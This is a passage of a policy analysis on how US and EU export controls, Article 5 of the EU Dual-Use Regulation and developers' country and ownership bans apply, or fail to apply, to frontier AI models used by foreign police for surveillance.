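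The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 addresses surveillance more directly. Its control list already included equipment for intercepting phone calls, monitoring internet traffic and breaking into devices. SIPRI calls these "single-use" technologies because their makers design them for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have been reluctant to list products with wide civilian uses for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools.

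Article 5 of the regulation therefore adds a catch-all for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". It applies if the product may be intended for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Internal repression includes torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention. The article can lead to a licence requirement in two ways:

- The national licensing authority tells the exporter that it needs a licence. The authority may know things about the customer that the exporter cannot find out, for example from its own country's intelligence services.
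- The exporter learns from its own checks that the customer intends a forbidden use, and must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

Article 5 does not depend on a list of countries or distinguish between police and soldiers. On paper, it therefore fits the police ministry better than any of the American rules. But SIPRI found in October 2024 that governments and exporters had made only limited use of it. One likely reason was that exporters did not understand when it applied. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the guidelines published that month did not include any.

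### Whether a general-purpose model can be "specially designed"

Article 5 covers only products that are "specially designed" for watching people covertly. The product must do this through data from computer or telecommunications systems, which it may collect, extract, monitor or analyse. The European Commission's legally non-binding guidelines, *Recomendación (UE) 2024/2659 de la Comisión* (2024), explain each part of the definition.

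A frontier model easily meets several parts of the definition. It can analyse messages, posts and location records, all of which come from such systems. Surveillance can be covert even when the data was collected in public, if someone later uses it for a purpose unknown to the person being watched. Someone who gave a weather app their location would not expect a police ministry to use it to work out which meetings they attended.

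The Commission reads "specially designed" to mean that the maker must have developed the product mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other possible uses. An ordinary general-purpose model therefore does not meet this definition. The guidelines also exclude software that tracks users' traffic on a network, because it can be used for surveillance but nobody designed it for that.

The answer could change for products built on a model. If a contractor retrained a model to sort intercepted messages by how dangerous the sender seems, it would be hard to name another main purpose for the result. A European company would face a similar problem if it exported a finished tool such as the Qianyue assistant, whose sales pitches described monitoring protests for the Chinese authorities. The company could still argue that the surveillance is not covert, because people who post publicly expect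 strangers to read their posts.

It is also unclear whether facial recognition systems count as designed for covert surveillance. Under the guidelines, tools for analysing stored video could qualify, but the EU wants each one "carefully examined" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). SIPRI doubts that a system using visible street cameras could meet the covert surveillance criterion.

In its *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to exclude general-purpose computing and argued that a product is not "specially designed" for surveillance merely because someone could misuse it. That is a fair reading of the words, and the opposite reading would cover databases, spreadsheets and most office computers. But it also means that the more tasks a model can do, the less likely Article 5 is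 to cover it, even if one of those tasks is reading everything a population writes.

Under the EU's AI Act, a customer who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider. Under Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the customer's purpose matters only if the product already qualifies as a cyber-surveillance item, which depends on its design. Lawmakers could drop this design requirement for AI systems that companies supply to police and intelligence agencies. Exporters would then have to check a limited number of government contracts, which is much less work than checking every software sale.

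### A police ministry's three routes to a model

Suppose a foreign police ministry wants to use a frontier model to read dissidents' messages and identify protest organisers. Its country is under no arms embargo or sanctions, and it is not on the Entity List. The ministry can download a model, use one in the cloud or buy a service from a local reseller.

| Route | American rules | EU rules | Who would know |
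|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model | None | Article 5 does not cover an ordinary model | Probably nobody outside the ministry |
| Cloud access to a closed model | No licence for ordinary use | Article 5 does not cover an ordinary model | The developer or cloud company, if it can see the prompts |
| Local reseller | No licence for ordinary use | Article 5 may cover a surveillance tool that the reseller imports from the EU | The reseller; the developer may see only a business account |

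American export rules generally do not apply to published software, so the ministry may download an open-weight model as freely as anyone else. The result would be much the same for a ministry in China. An American who helped a Chinese military intelligence unit run the downloaded model could break the rule on support, but the download itself would need no licence. A developer is unlikely to give the ministry a copy of a closed model's weights, which are its most valuable property, but since the withdrawal of ECCN 4E091 no rule specific to model weights would require a licence to do so.

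With cloud access, the weights stay on the company's servers and only text crosses the border. BIS has long held that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export of the software if the customer never receives a copy. The November 2026 rule would not apply either, because it covers only customers from arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and because the ministry needs too few chips. In practice, the main obstacle is the developer's usage policy, which is effective only if the developer can see the ministry's prompts.

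If the ministry were Iranian, American sanctions would forbid most services to it regardless of their purpose, so the seller would only need to identify the customer.

The reseller is harder for everyone to deal with, because it may sign up as an ordinary software company, build a "public opinion" service on the model and sell it to the ministry in its own country. If the reseller makes the tool itself, nothing designed for surveillance has crossed a border. If it imports a finished tool from a European company, Article 5 could apply, but only if that company knows what the ministry wants the tool for.

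American and European law set different standards for this knowledge. Under the American rules, an exporter "knows" something if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and it may not avoid finding out. BIS publishes lists of warning signs that exporters should look into. The EU guidelines require "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, a higher standard that favours exporters that ask few questions. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024) explains that the guidelines do ask for checks on every transaction. One warning sign is marketing material that emphasises a product's covert abilities. A developer that sells a general-purpose model has no such material, and a reseller can withhold its own from the developer.

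### Companies' bans by country and ownership

AI developers also restrict where they sell, and their rules cover cloud access, which export law largely does not regulate. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to organisations elsewhere if companies based in a country it does not serve own more than half of them, directly or indirectly. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can no longer buy access to Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

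Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries are located. It was also concerned that such companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

Like other user triggers, an ownership rule is easier to apply than a rule about purpose, because Anthropic can check company registers before it opens an account. The November 2026 chip rule similarly depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. But both rules rely on honest information about ownership, and people can avoid Anthropic's rule by using personal accounts, as some of the Chinese users caught doing surveillance work may have done.

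Ownership is also a poor guide to whether a customer will do harm. The ban excludes a Chinese-owned games studio that wants help with its code, while a police ministry in a supported country passes the ownership test however it treats its critics. The ban is better suited to keeping Claude away from a rival state than to protecting people from surveillance.

### Published weights, allied governments and use at home

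Export controls require sellers to ask permission, but a developer that publishes a model's weights has no individual buyers to ask about. A government could require a licence before publication, but this would also restrict researchers and small companies, and foreign developers could still publish their own models. In 2025 BIS chose not to control open weights, and its 2026 rule did not change this.

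The Trump administration has considered reviewing open models in another way. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in August that the framework exempted open-weight models but that they were considering including them. Such a review might delay or prevent the release of a model that can help make a weapon. Reviewers would have less reason to stop a model whose main relevance to surveillance is that it reads quickly and cheaply.

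The American rules also do little to restrict allied governments. They concentrate on arms-embargoed countries, and the 2025 weights rule let companies from allied countries hold advanced models on easier terms. The United States now promotes exports of complete AI packages, from chips to models. According to a 2026 government notice reproduced by Policy Risk, any organisation that owns a model in such a package, including an open-weight model, must be at least 51 per cent owned and controlled by US persons. This condition influences whose technology foreign governments buy, but does not limit how they use it.

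There are reasons to treat allies more leniently. Many have independent courts and data-protection laws, and requiring a licence for every sale to a friendly police force would delay much harmless work. However, alliances are based on foreign policy, and some governments that cooperate with Washington imprison their critics. Article 5 avoids this problem in principle because it applies to exports from the EU to any country. In practice, a licensing authority would have to conclude that a partner government was likely to commit serious human rights violations, and few authorities will want to put that in writing.

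Export controls do not cover domestic use. Article 5 covers exports from the EU, so it does not apply when a company in one member state sells a surveillance tool to the police in another. In 2021 someone infected the phone of the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis with Predator, a spyware product from a group of companies with an office in Greece. The Greek government denied using Predator. Whoever used it, Article 5 would not have required a licence for a sale inside Greece. Similarly, an American agency exports nothing when it buys phone-location records from an American broker and analyses them in the United States with an American model.
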